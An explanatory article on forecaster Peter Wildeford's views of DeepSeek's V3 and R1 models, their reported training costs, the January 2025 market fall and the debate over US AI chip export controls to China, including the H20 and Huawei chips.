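# Peter Wildeford on DeepSeek and Chinese AI capabilities

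## Wildeford, DeepSeek and the reaction of January 2025

Peter Wildeford is a forecaster and AI policy researcher in Washington. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company little known outside the industry, released a model close in ability to the best American ones, and a week later American technology shares fell sharply. Many investors and commentators concluded that advanced AI had become cheap to build and that the US limits on selling AI chips to China had failed. Wildeford took the reaction itself as a bad sign, and later that year he defended the chip limits in print.

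Wildeford co-founded the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank with a team that works on compute, the computing power (mostly from specialised chips) used to train and run AI models. He also helped found the research group Rethink Priorities and, before that, worked as a data scientist in healthcare, finance and logistics, according to his IAPS staff biography, *Peter Wildeford*. He was IAPS's Chief Advisory Executive, then became its Chief Strategy Officer in the reshuffle described in IAPS's *The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy Appoints Jenny Marron*. He is now Head of Policy at the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group that seeks bipartisan support for policies to prepare the United States for superintelligence. MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, gives him that title in its profile, *Peter Wildeford*, and the Future of Life Institute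 introduced him the same way on its podcast.

His standing as a forecaster rests mainly on Metaculus, a site where people assign probabilities to future events and are scored once the outcomes are known. MATS lists him among the site's top 20 forecasters. He describes himself in his newsletter, *The Power Law*, as "ranked top 1% every year since 2022", according to Reletter's directory entry for it. His stated forecasting interests include wars, elections, geopolitics and technology. His record is good evidence that he weighs uncertain questions well, but much weaker evidence for any particular claim he makes about Chinese chips.

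### What DeepSeek released

DeepSeek belongs to High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that already owned a large stock of chips for algorithmic trading. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, has said that the fund's money lets the lab concentrate on research instead of products, according to *DeepSeek unstacked*, a round-up of newsletter writing about the company. People who followed Chinese AI closely already knew of DeepSeek before 2025. *I don’t believe DeepSeek crashed Nvidia’s stock*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, notes that in May 2024 the newsletter named DeepSeek as one of three Chinese companies to watch. DeepSeek's V2 model then had the best score of any Chinese model on MMLU, a broad exam for language models.

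V3 followed in late December 2024. It is a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, with 671 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. It uses a "mixture of experts" design, in which the network contains many specialised blocks and a small routing component picks a few of them to process each fragment of text. Only 37 billion parameters, about 5.5 percent, are active at a time, which saves a great deal of calculation, although the whole model still has to be held in memory. In *DeepSeek v3*, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz thought the model was plausibly on the level of OpenAI's GPT-4o but not as good as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. The famous figure of about $5.6 million is V3's reported training cost.

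DeepSeek released R1, the model that made it famous, on 20 January 2025, the day of President Trump's second inauguration. R1 is a reasoning model, which means that before it answers, it writes out a long chain of intermediate steps in which it can try an approach, find a mistake and start again. OpenAI had introduced this type of model a few months earlier with o1. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* explains that o1 was new because its performance improved when it had more time, and so more compute, to work out an answer. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) makes the same point about R1. Both models also benefit from more compute in training.

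DeepSeek built R1 on top of V3, largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems, and training rewards good results and strengthens the habits that led to them, so nobody has to write out the correct reasoning by hand. In an experimental version called R1-Zero, DeepSeek's researchers saw the model begin to spend longer on problems and go back over its first approach. Mowshowitz quotes their description in *On DeepSeek's r1*. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, noticed that R1 and an early version of o1 used the same words, "wait" and "alternatively", when checking their earlier steps.

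Schulman's remark is one of dozens that Mowshowitz gathered in *DeepSeek Panic at the App Store*, a long post written as the markets fell. Several others concern how surprising R1 should have been. The AI researcher Dibya Ghosh had spent six months on a similar training set-up two years earlier but could not get it to work because the underlying models were not good enough. Dan Hendrycks, another researcher, argued that once a strong base model existed and o1 had shown the way, repeating the result was not the hard part and did not take much compute. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, had bet that a Chinese lab would do it within three months of o1's release. Mowshowitz gave Ball credit but only half agreed. He had expected a Chinese reasoning model eventually, but saw no good reason to have expected one this good so soon.

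How good R1 looked depended on the test. Ball (2025), in *What DeepSeek r1 Means*, called it the first model to match o1 publicly. On LM Arena, which ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers, R1 came third overall, level with o1 at about a twentieth of the price. Mowshowitz considered that ranking deeply flawed because it also put some plainly weaker models near the top, and he rated R1 slightly below o1. The researcher Jenia Jitsev tested R1 on the AIW reasoning problems and found it well behind o1-preview, about equal to Claude Sonnet, and clearly ahead of every other open model. The fairest short description is probably that R1 was close to o1 and far cheaper.

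"Open" here means open-weight, so anyone can download the trained parameters, run the model and adapt it, which outsiders cannot do with ChatGPT or Claude. DeepSeek also published a detailed account of its methods. Both choices made the release more alarming to competitors, whose customers could now host a rival model themselves.

### The chip rules behind the argument

The United States introduced its export controls on advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment for China in October 2022. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips used for AI, responded with the H800, a less advanced chip made to comply with the new rules. Nvidia could sell it to Chinese customers for about a year, until the government tightened the controls in October 2023 to cover the H800 too, as Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) explained in testimony to the House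 science committee. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) dates the real effect of the controls from the October 2023 rules.

DeepSeek says that it trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025) could not independently confirm the number, but calculated that the company's methods would deliver the reported efficiency on that hardware. V3 appeared in December 2024, more than a year after the ban on the H800. This does not necessarily mean that anyone broke the ban, because H800s that Chinese companies bought lawfully in the summer of 2023 still worked.

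### 27 January 2025

On 21 January, the day after R1's release, Trump announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI data centres, alongside OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. DeepSeek's reported training cost, also in the news that week, was roughly one ninety-thousandth of that sum, though the two figures measure different things.

The public met DeepSeek mainly through its phone app, available since 11 January. It entered the top ten of the US App Store with around 300,000 downloads a day worldwide, about as many as Anthropic's Claude app had received in the whole previous month. By 27 January it had overtaken ChatGPT on the iPhone, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Mowshowitz explained its popularity mostly by mundane factors: the app was free, had no ads, and ran a very good model whose reasoning users could read as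 it worked, which o1 did not allow. Alarmed press coverage then brought in more users. He also noted that a top ranking can mean little. RedNote, another Chinese app, had held first place two weeks before, and DeepSeek was number 11 on Android phones.

Technology shares fell that Monday. Nvidia was down 11 percent when Mowshowitz wrote, with trading still under way. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) reports that the Nasdaq fell more than 3 percent that day. Trump called DeepSeek "a wake-up call". The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called it a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957.

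It is less clear that R1 caused the fall. V3 had been public for a month and R1 for a week, and anyone could have read the technical papers. Understanding AI rejected the link to Nvidia's shares in the title of its article. Mowshowitz thought DeepSeek was the trigger, but more because it changed investors' mood than because it revealed anything new about costs. Investors had bought Nvidia partly out of enthusiasm, and those who had bought with borrowed money had to sell once the price dropped. Bitcoin also fell by more than 5 percent over the same 24 hours, though a cheap Chinese language model is no obvious reason to sell Bitcoin. Prices partly recovered later that week, as CFR's *DeepSeek* records, and Nvidia had made up most of its loss within about a month, according to the journalist Garrison Lovely. The fall is decent evidence of what investors feared that Monday, but it is close to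 worthless as evidence about the cost of building AI.

Venture capital firms had invested heavily in AI companies on the theory that good models needed "armies of engineers and war chests of chips" (Fortune, 2025). The fear was that DeepSeek had disproved this theory. On the day of the fall, McKenna (2025) wrote in the same magazine of a model "built on a shoestring budget". Engineers were worried too. An anonymous poster, apparently from inside Meta, complained that each of the dozens of "leaders" in the company's generative AI group earned more than V3 had cost to train, and asked how management would justify that. The news site The Information reported that Meta had set up four "war rooms" to study DeepSeek's work.

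The second conclusion mattered more to policymakers in Washington than to investors. Some argued that if a Chinese lab could do this with second-rate chips, US export controls were useless or had even pushed Chinese engineers to become more efficient. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, told the news agency AFP, in a story that Seed Daily carried, that the controls were "ineffective at preventing other countries from developing frontier models".

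### Wildeford's response

In his best-known comment from that week, Wildeford wrote that watching everyone "lose their minds" over DeepSeek "does not reassure me that we will handle AI progress well." R1 was a strong model that arrived somewhat sooner than most people expected, using an approach that OpenAI had already shown to work. If that was enough to prompt talk of Sputnik and a rush to rethink national policy, the reaction to a larger surprise could be much worse. Mowshowitz also worried that a belief that the US had fallen behind China would push its government into something reckless, and he compared the atmosphere to the "missile gap" scare of the Cold War.

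Wildeford also said, in Mowshowitz's paraphrase, that American capital spending on AI, which pays for chips and data centres, would continue to rise. This bears directly on the first of the two conclusions, because companies that believed frontier AI had become cheap might be expected to order fewer chips. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, gave a reason why they would not when he invoked the Jevons paradox, in which people sometimes use so much more of a thing once it becomes efficient that total consumption rises. One sceptic in the same exchange doubted that this would hold if models became small enough to run on a laptop. Mowshowitz replied that DeepSeek's main models were nowhere near that small, and that people who wanted the best results would still want powerful hardware. He also inferred from Wildeford's point that DeepSeek would struggle to keep up without much more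 funding. He thought China could well supply the money, and that access to chips would then become the constraint that mattered.

Some others who resisted the panic did not share Wildeford's politics. Ball described himself as a sceptic of the export controls, but he denied that R1 showed that they were failing, that compute had stopped mattering or that the American lead was over. His view is more valuable here than a supporter's would be, because the opposite conclusion would have supported his scepticism.

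Wildeford publicly defended the export controls that summer. On 6 August he published "Z.ai and Huawei aren't defeating US export controls" in *The Power Law* (Wildeford, 2025). Z.ai is another Chinese model developer, and Huawei is the country's best-known designer of AI chips. His subtitle warned that loosening the restrictions at that point "would surrender America's technological advantage", which assumes that the United States still had an advantage to lose half a year after R1. In a companion essay of 1 September, *Compute is a strategic resource*, Erich Grunewald, an IAPS researcher who also writes for the newsletter, argued that computing power still decides who wins the AI race.

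## What DeepSeek's models cost

In the week of the market fall, a commentator named Robert Sterling asked whether OpenAI and Anthropic could take the best parts of DeepSeek's work and use their much larger stocks of chips to train something stronger. Wildeford replied that "this is 100% correct" and that the American companies already had more powerful models. Mowshowitz reproduces the exchange in *DeepSeek Lemon, It's Wednesday*.

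Wildeford's answer is about who gains from cheap training, and it would hold whether V3 cost $6 million or $60 million. It assumes that DeepSeek's efficiency gains were real, since otherwise there would be nothing worth copying. Other people analyzed the dollar figure in detail, and most of them reached positions close to his.

### Where $5.576 million comes from

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) calculates the cost of the training run by multiplying the hours that DeepSeek's H800 chips spent on it by $2, the assumed price of renting one chip for an hour.

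| Stage of training | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Context extension | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

In pre-training, the long first stage, V3 learned to predict text from 14.8 trillion tokens (fragments of words). Each trillion tokens took 180,000 chip-hours. Context extension then taught it to handle longer documents, and post-training made it a usable assistant. The three stages took 2.788 million chip-hours in total, equivalent to running 2,048 chips continuously for about 57 days.

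In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took the figure at face value but pointed out that outsiders can verify only the model's size, not how much text DeepSeek trained it on. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses general formulas to estimate that such a model should need 2.5 million chip-hours, about a tenth less than DeepSeek reported. (Its cost estimate is only $2.9 million because it assumes much cheaper chip time.) This check and the University of Virginia's both rely on DeepSeek's own description of the model, so they cannot rule out that the description is false, but they make a hidden training run many times larger seem unlikely.

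### What the figure leaves out

The $5.576 million is a final-run cost, the rental price of the chip time for the one run that produced the released model. Total development cost covers everything a company spends to produce the model. Right after giving the figure, DeepSeek's engineers wrote that it excluded earlier research and trial experiments on architecture, algorithms and data. That caveat got lost as the number spread, and some critics then overcorrected. Palmer Luckey, the founder of the defence company Anduril, called the number bogus. Mowshowitz accepted the number but thought the usual comparison was bogus, because people were treating the computing cost of training V3 as the full cost of creating R1.

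The experiments left out of the $5 million figure probably cost a lot. Allen told Congress that DeepSeek ran hundreds of them before the final run, and that this made it unfair to compare $5 million with the hundreds of millions American firms need. He added that the figure left out post-training, which is not quite right, since the table lists five thousand chip-hours for it. But that number is suspiciously small. During post-training DeepSeek used distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, to give V3 some of the reasoning ability of an unreleased model in the R1 series. Those chip-hours could hardly have covered training that other model too.

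DeepSeek has not published what its experiments cost. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping Up with the GPTs*, two other Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu, spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. If DeepSeek does the same, experiments alone would more than double the cost of V3.

The $5.5 million also excludes the cost of people, data and machines. Ball described it as a marginal cost, which is what one more run costs a company that already has chips, a data centre and staff. Mowshowitz made a related point about the $2 rent, which DeepSeek did not pay because it trained V3 on its own cluster. Its engineers had tuned that cluster closely to their software, which made training more efficient. Somebody who rented 2,048 ordinary H800s for 57 days might not have been able to produce V3.

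The cost of DeepSeek's machines depends on how many are counted. *DeepSeek Debates*, a report by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, gives the most quoted estimate, 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips. These include around 10,000 H800s, around 10,000 H100s (the full-strength version, never legal to sell to China), and H20s, a later chip for the Chinese market with less computing power but high memory bandwidth. Amodei described them all as H100s but later corrected himself. He put the cost of the 50,000 chips at around $1 billion, while warning that the report might not be true.

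A billion dollars for 50,000 chips is $20,000 each. At that price, the 2,048 chips that trained V3 would cost about $41 million, more than seven times the famous figure. SemiAnalysis's own estimate for the fleet is higher, about $1.6 billion, because it covers whole servers. That is $32,000 per chip, or about $66 million for V3's share. SemiAnalysis estimates that operating the fleet costs another $944 million.

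DeepSeek still had the chips after the 57 days, though, so $41 million is not the true cost of V3. At the $2 an hour DeepSeek assumed, renting out a $20,000 chip would recover its price in 10,000 hours, or about fourteen months, so the assumed rent was not absurdly low. The $41 million matters for estimating what a newcomer would need before it could start. The billion is harder to attribute to DeepSeek alone, since High-Flyer shares the fleet and uses it for trading as well as research. Still, if the estimate is roughly right, Amodei was justified in saying that DeepSeek's spending as a company was "not vastly different" from that of American labs.

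### The step from V3 to R1

In January 2025 outsiders could only guess what it had cost to turn V3 into R1. Amodei guessed that it was very cheap, and Mowshowitz, in *DeepSeek Don't Panic*, supposed a few million dollars. On 17 September 2025 Nature published the peer-reviewed account of R1, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* by Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025). The paper's supplementary material put the cost at $294,000, as Scientific American reported in *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

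*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek ran 512 H800s for about 198 hours to make the experimental R1-Zero and about 80 hours to make R1, and used another 5,000 chip-hours to create training data. The total is roughly 147,000 chip-hours, which at $2 each comes to the published figure of about $294,000. Amodei's earlier guess was close, while Mowshowitz's was about ten times too high.

The disclosure made it easy to repeat January's mistake. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* compared the figure with the much higher ones reported for US rivals. But R1 is V3 with further training, so making R1 from scratch means paying for both final runs, which together cost about $5.87 million. That total still excludes DeepSeek's earlier trials on a smaller model with 30 billion parameters, which used older A100 chips.

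Hendrycks had attributed the low cost of this step to the strong base model. Amodei added that reinforcement learning for reasoning was new, and companies were still spending so little on it that going from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains. He expected such easy gains to end as everyone spent more. A group at UC Berkeley built Sky-T1, a small reasoning model, from an existing open model for an additional $450, by Mowshowitz's account.

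### Comparing like with like

A fair comparison is between final training runs, and one is possible with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B because its training hours are also public. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s and performed as well as or better than Llama, which took 30.84 million on the better H100s. At $2 per GPU-hour, Llama's run would have cost about $62 million, eleven times as much as V3's.

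This is the best evidence that DeepSeek had done something impressive, and its published methods explain much of how it did so. The mixture-of-experts design probably explains the most. Llama uses all of its 405 billion parameters on every token, while V3 uses 37 billion, which is also about eleven times fewer. In such designs, the router tends to send too much work to a few experts and leave the others idle. The usual remedy is to penalise imbalance during training, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert a score adjustment that affects only the routing. After every training step, the system slightly lowers the scores of overloaded experts and raises those of underused ones.

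Other savings came from how DeepSeek used its hardware. It did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take up less memory and are faster to process than the longer numbers developers normally use. H800s calculate as fast as H100s but exchange data more slowly, so the engineers scheduled the work to keep chips calculating while data moved between them. They also cut the memory needed for inference (running the finished model to produce answers). A language model normally stores two sets of vectors, called keys and values, for every token it has read, so the memory needed grows with the length of the text. V3 instead stores a much smaller compressed vector for each token and reconstructs the keys and values from it.

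CSIS regards such advances as genuine breakthroughs and warns against dismissing DeepSeek's work as theft or propaganda. Amodei, a competitor, also called the innovations "genuine and impressive", but he objected to the choice of American model for the comparison. He said Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train, far less than the billions popularly claimed, and that Anthropic had trained it 9 to 12 months earlier. He judged V3 close to American models 7 to 10 months older, for a good deal less money.

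By his reckoning, that was roughly to be expected. Algorithmic efficiency keeps improving, so developers need less compute to reach a given level of capability. Amodei guessed that these gains, together with better use of hardware, were cutting the cost of a given level about fourfold a year. By late 2024, a model as good as Sonnet should therefore have been three or four times cheaper than Sonnet. He also thought V3 was weaker than Sonnet, by about as much as halving the compute would explain. Together, these estimates imply that V3 should have been about eight times cheaper than Sonnet just by keeping to the trend. If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 was a little over five times cheaper. DeepSeek would have beaten the trend only if Sonnet had cost more than about $45 million.

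Two of the inputs to this argument are Amodei's own judgments. In 2020 his team estimated the yearly gain from algorithms alone at about 1.7 times. At that rate V3 should have been only three or four times cheaper than Sonnet, which would put DeepSeek comfortably ahead of the trend. Amodei believed that progress had sped up since then, and he may well be right, but he runs a rival company and Anthropic has not published Sonnet's exact cost. His figures do rule out the comparison of $6 million against billions that frightened people in January. The serious disagreement is over whether DeepSeek was somewhat ahead of or behind an existing trend.

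### Cheaper training and bigger budgets

Like Nadella, Amodei expected cheaper training to raise total spending, and an illustration of his helps show why. Suppose a $1 million model solves 20 percent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 percent, and a $100 million model 60 percent, so that each further 20 points requires a model that costs ten times as much. If training becomes four times as efficient, a company that was spending $100 million can get the same 60 percent for $25 million, or spend $100 million again and get about 72 percent. It can also train a model that solves 80 percent for $250 million. That model used to cost $1 billion, which the company may have considered too much. If the company trains it now, cheaper training will have raised its training budget to two and a half times what it was.

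Wildeford's reply to Sterling fits this argument, because the companies with the most chips can use DeepSeek's methods to go further along the curve. Early evidence supported him. Morgan Stanley asked around the industry that week and consistently heard that DeepSeek was not changing anyone's plans to buy chips.

The argument holds only if better models are worth the extra money. Many customers are happy with a model that is good enough, and for them DeepSeek just lowered the price. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for o1, while DeepSeek charged $2.19 for R1. *Three Takeaways from DeepSeek's Big Week* says this 27-fold gap drew wide attention to a fall in prices that was already under way. Amodei gave an earlier example, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months after the original GPT-4 and outscored it on almost all benchmarks at about a tenth of the price. Prices are weak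 evidence of costs, since they include whatever profit the seller wants, and DeepSeek had a hedge fund behind it. But its low prices put pressure on competitors whatever its costs were. Lovely argued that AI companies were racing to become profitable before their products became commodities, and that DeepSeek had just made the race longer.

That pressure has lasted. In mid-2026 the programmer Simon Willison thought DeepSeek's V4 Flash might be the best-value model available. It cost $0.27 per million output tokens, about an eighth of R1's price. On a chart by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, models of similar or lower ability cost about ten times more per task, though several American and Chinese models were more capable.

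DeepSeek sells its models cheaply, but the company is not cheap to run. In 2024 Liang said that "money has never been the problem for us" and that the problem was the ban on advanced chips. By the summer of 2026 he was seeking outside investors, and he spent about four hours answering their questions in what he thought was a private session. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* describes how a transcript leaked and Bloomberg then reported on 25 July that DeepSeek had paused its next fundraising round.

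## Whether export controls had failed

The claim that DeepSeek had exposed the export controls as a failure rests on a short argument:

1. The United States introduced the controls to keep China from building frontier AI models.
2. DeepSeek built one.
3. It did so while the controls were in force.
4. Therefore the controls failed.

Ding's January remark to AFP follows this pattern, and in August 2025 the technology executive Aaron Ginn and the chip company Nvidia made similar arguments. Wildeford rejects the conclusion. The fullest statement of his reasons is probably a 2025 comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think*. The thread gives the commenter's name only as "Peter", but he is very likely Wildeford, because he works on chip export policy and Grunewald, Wildeford's colleague at IAPS, argues the same side in the thread.

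### What the controls were meant to do

Peter disputes the first premise. He writes that nobody can control every chip, and that the goal is "to control enough of the chips enough of the time" to give the United States a structural advantage. With ten times China's compute, the United States could run ten times as many AI agents even if Chinese models were just as good. On this view, the controls can be working even if China produces one excellent model.

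Other defenders of the controls describe their purpose similarly. CNAS's *Scrapping AI Export Controls Is Self-Defeating* (2025) calls them a "speed bump" that was never meant to block China completely. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* treats them as a way to stay ahead in AI, and expects the compute needed to keep growing. Training GPT-4 took about 25,000 chips, and by 2030 a leading model might need millions. A shortage that a clever lab can work around at GPT-4's scale could be crippling by then.

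Even a more critical account, The Diplomat's *DeepSeek Reflects Both the Success and Failure of US Tech Containment* (2025), describes the aim in relative terms, as containing China's rise and keeping American technological dominance, which suggests that this standard was not invented after DeepSeek's success. It argues that controls can work as designed and still miss that aim. A lab short of chips might still make models that are good enough for most buyers and give them away, and a compute advantage does not prevent other companies from adopting them. Lohn (2026), in *Andrew Lohn Testimony*, told a congressional commission that American companies had already lost the lead in open models, and that even major US firms were running Chinese ones on their own servers.

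### Chips bought before the ban

Wildeford answered the second premise by telling Sterling that American companies already had more powerful models. The third premise is true only in a weak sense, since DeepSeek could have bought its H800s legally before the ban. There was ample opportunity to do so, as Allen told Congress that Nvidia's sales in China exceeded $9 billion in the year the H800 was on sale. The University of Virginia found no technical evidence that DeepSeek had evaded the controls. It also warned that investigators cannot reliably tell from a finished model which chips trained it, so the absence of evidence is only mildly reassuring.

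Controls also act with a delay. In the forum thread, Grunewald estimates that a company needs 6 to 12 months to buy and install chips and another 6 to 18 months to develop a model on them. By that estimate, the tightened rules of October 2023 should have begun to affect Chinese models between late 2024 and spring 2026. V3 came out at the start of that period. Mowshowitz's *DeepSeek Panic at the App Store* reproduces a list of replies that includes the same point and a prediction that the controls would start to bind in 2025 and 2026.

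Both CNAS and the forum comment cite Liang's statement that the chip embargo was his company's main problem. The statement is credible because a founder promoting his lab has little reason to advertise a weakness. But he made it in 2024, before V3 and R1, so it cannot show whether DeepSeek's later efficiency gains eased the shortage. Apparently they did not ease it enough, since Mowshowitz took the paper for V3.2, released in late 2025, to show that more compute would have produced a far more capable model.

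Showing that export controls had failed requires comparing what DeepSeek built with what it would have built if it could have bought as many chips as it could afford. Without that comparison, the conclusion would not follow even if all three premises were true. Peter points out that OpenAI can order a million of Nvidia's GB300 chips and that no Chinese company can order nearly as many.

### Efficiency and Huawei

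The main opposing view is that the controls made Chinese AI stronger. Two days after the market fall, Brookings suggested that the controls might be speeding up China's progress, because a shortage of chips pushed its engineers to get more out of each one. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) makes a similar case, attributing DeepSeek's results to better memory management and synthetic data (training material that AI models generate). But it accepts that the controls limit how much compute Chinese companies have.

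A shortage of chips can push a lab to become more efficient and still leave it worse off. Suppose a lab has a tenth of a rival's chips and learns to use each one twice as well. It then has a fifth of the rival's effective compute, but it loses that gain once the rival copies its methods. Wildeford expected American companies to benefit from DeepSeek's methods because DeepSeek had published them. For the controls to backfire in this way, the gain in efficiency would have to outweigh the missing chips and be hard to copy.

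The argument about domestic chipmaking is stronger. Before the controls, Chinese developers mostly bought Nvidia chips and wrote their software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Tech Policy Press' *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* describes how doubts about future supply then pushed them towards Huawei, which used the demand to expand research and production. There was a precedent in smartphones. Brookings' *Ball game's over* recounts how Huawei, after the United States cut it off from American technology, launched the Mate 60 Pro in 2023 with an advanced processor made in China.

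Chinese companies preferred Nvidia chips while they could get them, so the controls gave Huawei customers it might otherwise have struggled to win. The usual reply is that Beijing was always going to build its own chip industry. Hausenloy (2025) notes in *Exporting H20 Chips to China Undermines America’s AI Edge* that it had already spent billions on this over two decades. That is a good answer about the government's plans, but it doesn't address the companies' preference for Nvidia.

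But Huawei still has to get the chips made, and US rules also restrict the machines that make them. The historian Chris Miller argues in AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* that the loss of high-end tools has also held back Chinese production of high-bandwidth memory, which AI processors need to work efficiently. According to the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), some critics of the controls would sell China chips but tighten the limits on chipmaking equipment.

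Much of the remaining disagreement is about time. According to ICLE, the technology analyst Ben Thompson and others argue that if transformative AI is ten or more years away, China will have its own chip industry by then, and the controls will mainly have cost American firms revenue. Peter partly agrees. He thinks China could largely catch up in chipmaking after 2035, but that the controls matter a great deal before then. He adds that a two- or three-year advantage in compute could be decisive if AI speeds up AI research.

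David, who wrote the forum post, had started from the opposite view. He argued that if powerful AI comes soon, it is too late for chip policy to matter, and if it comes slowly, the technology will spread anyway. Grunewald answered that there were many possible timelines between these two, because a chip rule made in 2025 could affect Chinese models by 2027, and a rule on equipment by about 2030. David then added a note to his post accepting that export controls probably would matter. He remained doubtful about the wider strategy and thought a fight over hardware could damage the cooperation needed to keep AI under control.

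### What would count as failure

A determined defender of export controls could explain away almost any good Chinese model by pointing to delay, old stockpiles or smuggling. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told CNN that the goals of the controls should be "well-articulated and tested over time", Benzinga reported. He had an obvious interest in the result, but his demand is reasonable.

The defenders' own claims suggest some tests of whether the policy has failed. If the aim is a large advantage in compute, the policy fails when Chinese developers get close to American levels, legally or not. On Grunewald's numbers, defenders could cite delay only until around spring 2026, so Chinese models that consistently matched the best American ones after that date would be strong evidence that the compute shortage did not matter much. The policy would also be failing if Chinese labs could routinely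 train frontier models on large numbers of Chinese chips. Peter wrote that DeepSeek had tried all year to train on Huawei's chips without success, which made that outcome look remote in 2025.

One cheap, clever model would not settle any of these questions. In August 2025 Ginn argued that one did.

### The Z.ai dispute

Ginn is a co-founder of Hydra Host, a company that supplies AI computing. His op-ed, *China’s Z.ai and America’s Self-Defeating AI Strategy*, appeared in the Wall Street Journal on 6 August. Z.ai, which was under US sanctions, had just released an open model called GLM-4.5, priced at 13 percent of DeepSeek's cost. Ginn wrote that it matched or exceeded Western standards in coding, reasoning and using software tools. It ran on eight of Nvidia's H20 chips, about half the hardware that DeepSeek's model needed. Ginn thought this made it "painfully obvious" that restricting chip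 exports was not working.

Wildeford published his own post on Z.ai the same day and took the opposite position on both the evidence and the policy. Four days later CNAS replied to Ginn directly, arguing that the limits on the H20 had seemed to be working until Huang lobbied to have them lifted. TBPN Digest's *Aaron Ginn* (2025) reports that Ginn said in an interview that the controls had made China a world leader in efficiency, while American labs felt no pressure to cut the cost of inference. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says H20 export controls didn't stop China's AI progress* (2025) reports that on 15 August Nvidia endorsed Ginn on social media, arguing that China had kept advancing while the H20 was banned from April to July.

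The figure of eight chips is for running the model, not training it, so it is much less impressive than it sounds. Running a model requires enough memory to hold its parameters. At one byte each, V3's 671 billion parameters take up 671 gigabytes, which is too much for one chip but manageable for a small group. GLM-4.5 has 355 billion parameters, a little over half as many, so it needs about half the hardware. Training takes far more chips, and V3's final run alone used 2,048 for about two months.

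Eight chips also run only one copy of the model. A company with millions of users needs many copies, so inference can take as much hardware as training or more. Ginn's eight chips were also all Nvidia's. If anything, his example showed how useful an H20 was to a Chinese lab, which was one of the main arguments against selling it. Nvidia's point about the three-month ban is weak because installing new chips and training a model on them takes longer than three months.

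Z.ai produced a more serious challenge in 2026. The company says it trained its GLM-5 family on roughly 100,000 Huawei processors, with no Nvidia hardware at any stage. *Z.ai free GLM-5.2 tops the open-weight AI rankings on all-Huawei silicon*, published by Tom's Hardware, reported this claim and concluded that the controls had "evidently failed". On a test of command-line work, GLM-5.2 scored 81, a few points behind two leading American models and ahead of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Because Z.ai's claim is about training, it bears directly on whether Chinese chips can replace American ones.

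Some specialists doubted the claim, noting that Z.ai's own announcement of GLM-5 mentioned Huawei chips for running the model but not for training it. DeepSeek and Huawei worked together before the launch of DeepSeek's V4 so that it would run well on Chinese chips, but Eye on China's *Where Are They Now* calls its training hardware contested and cites reports of a mixture of H800s and Huawei chips. Chinese chips are clearly now good enough to run frontier Chinese models, but it is much less clear whether they can replace Nvidia's in training. If Z.ai's account is accurate, Wildeford's side has lost one of its better arguments.

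### The H20

The H20 was the first big test of how strictly Washington would maintain its export controls after R1. Its value comes from memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read stored data. To generate one token for one user, the chip has to read V3's 37 billion active parameters, or about 37 gigabytes, and this usually takes longer than the calculation. Training processes large batches of text at once, so each read serves many tokens and calculating speed matters more. The H20 is therefore much better suited to inference than to training.

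This mattered more after o1 and R1, because reasoning models write so much before they answer. In April 2025 Wildeford told Hausenloy that the H20 had "vastly superior bandwidth and latency" (the delay before data arrives) compared with anything China could make. He said Chinese companies were buying hundreds of thousands of these chips to power their AI. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, made the same technical point in a July letter (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar Warns Against Undermining U.S. AI Advantage in Nvidia-China Review*, 2025). Hausenloy worried less that H20s would help China train better models than that they would let it offer existing ones to many more people.

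Policy changed direction several times that year. In early April the administration reportedly dropped a plan to restrict the chip after Huang attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago. The Commerce Department restricted it later that month, but by July it had promised Nvidia licences, S&P Global reported. In August the government let sales resume in return for 15 percent of the revenue, a reversal that Miller, Heim and Schneider (2025) discussed on the ChinaTalk podcast.

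Huang had persuaded Trump by arguing that America was better off if China relied on US-designed chips than if it had none (Phenomenal World, 2025). ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) later made the case in more detail, arguing that developers who move to another chip platform face costly delays and may never come back, and that sales to China pay for the research that keeps American chipmakers ahead.

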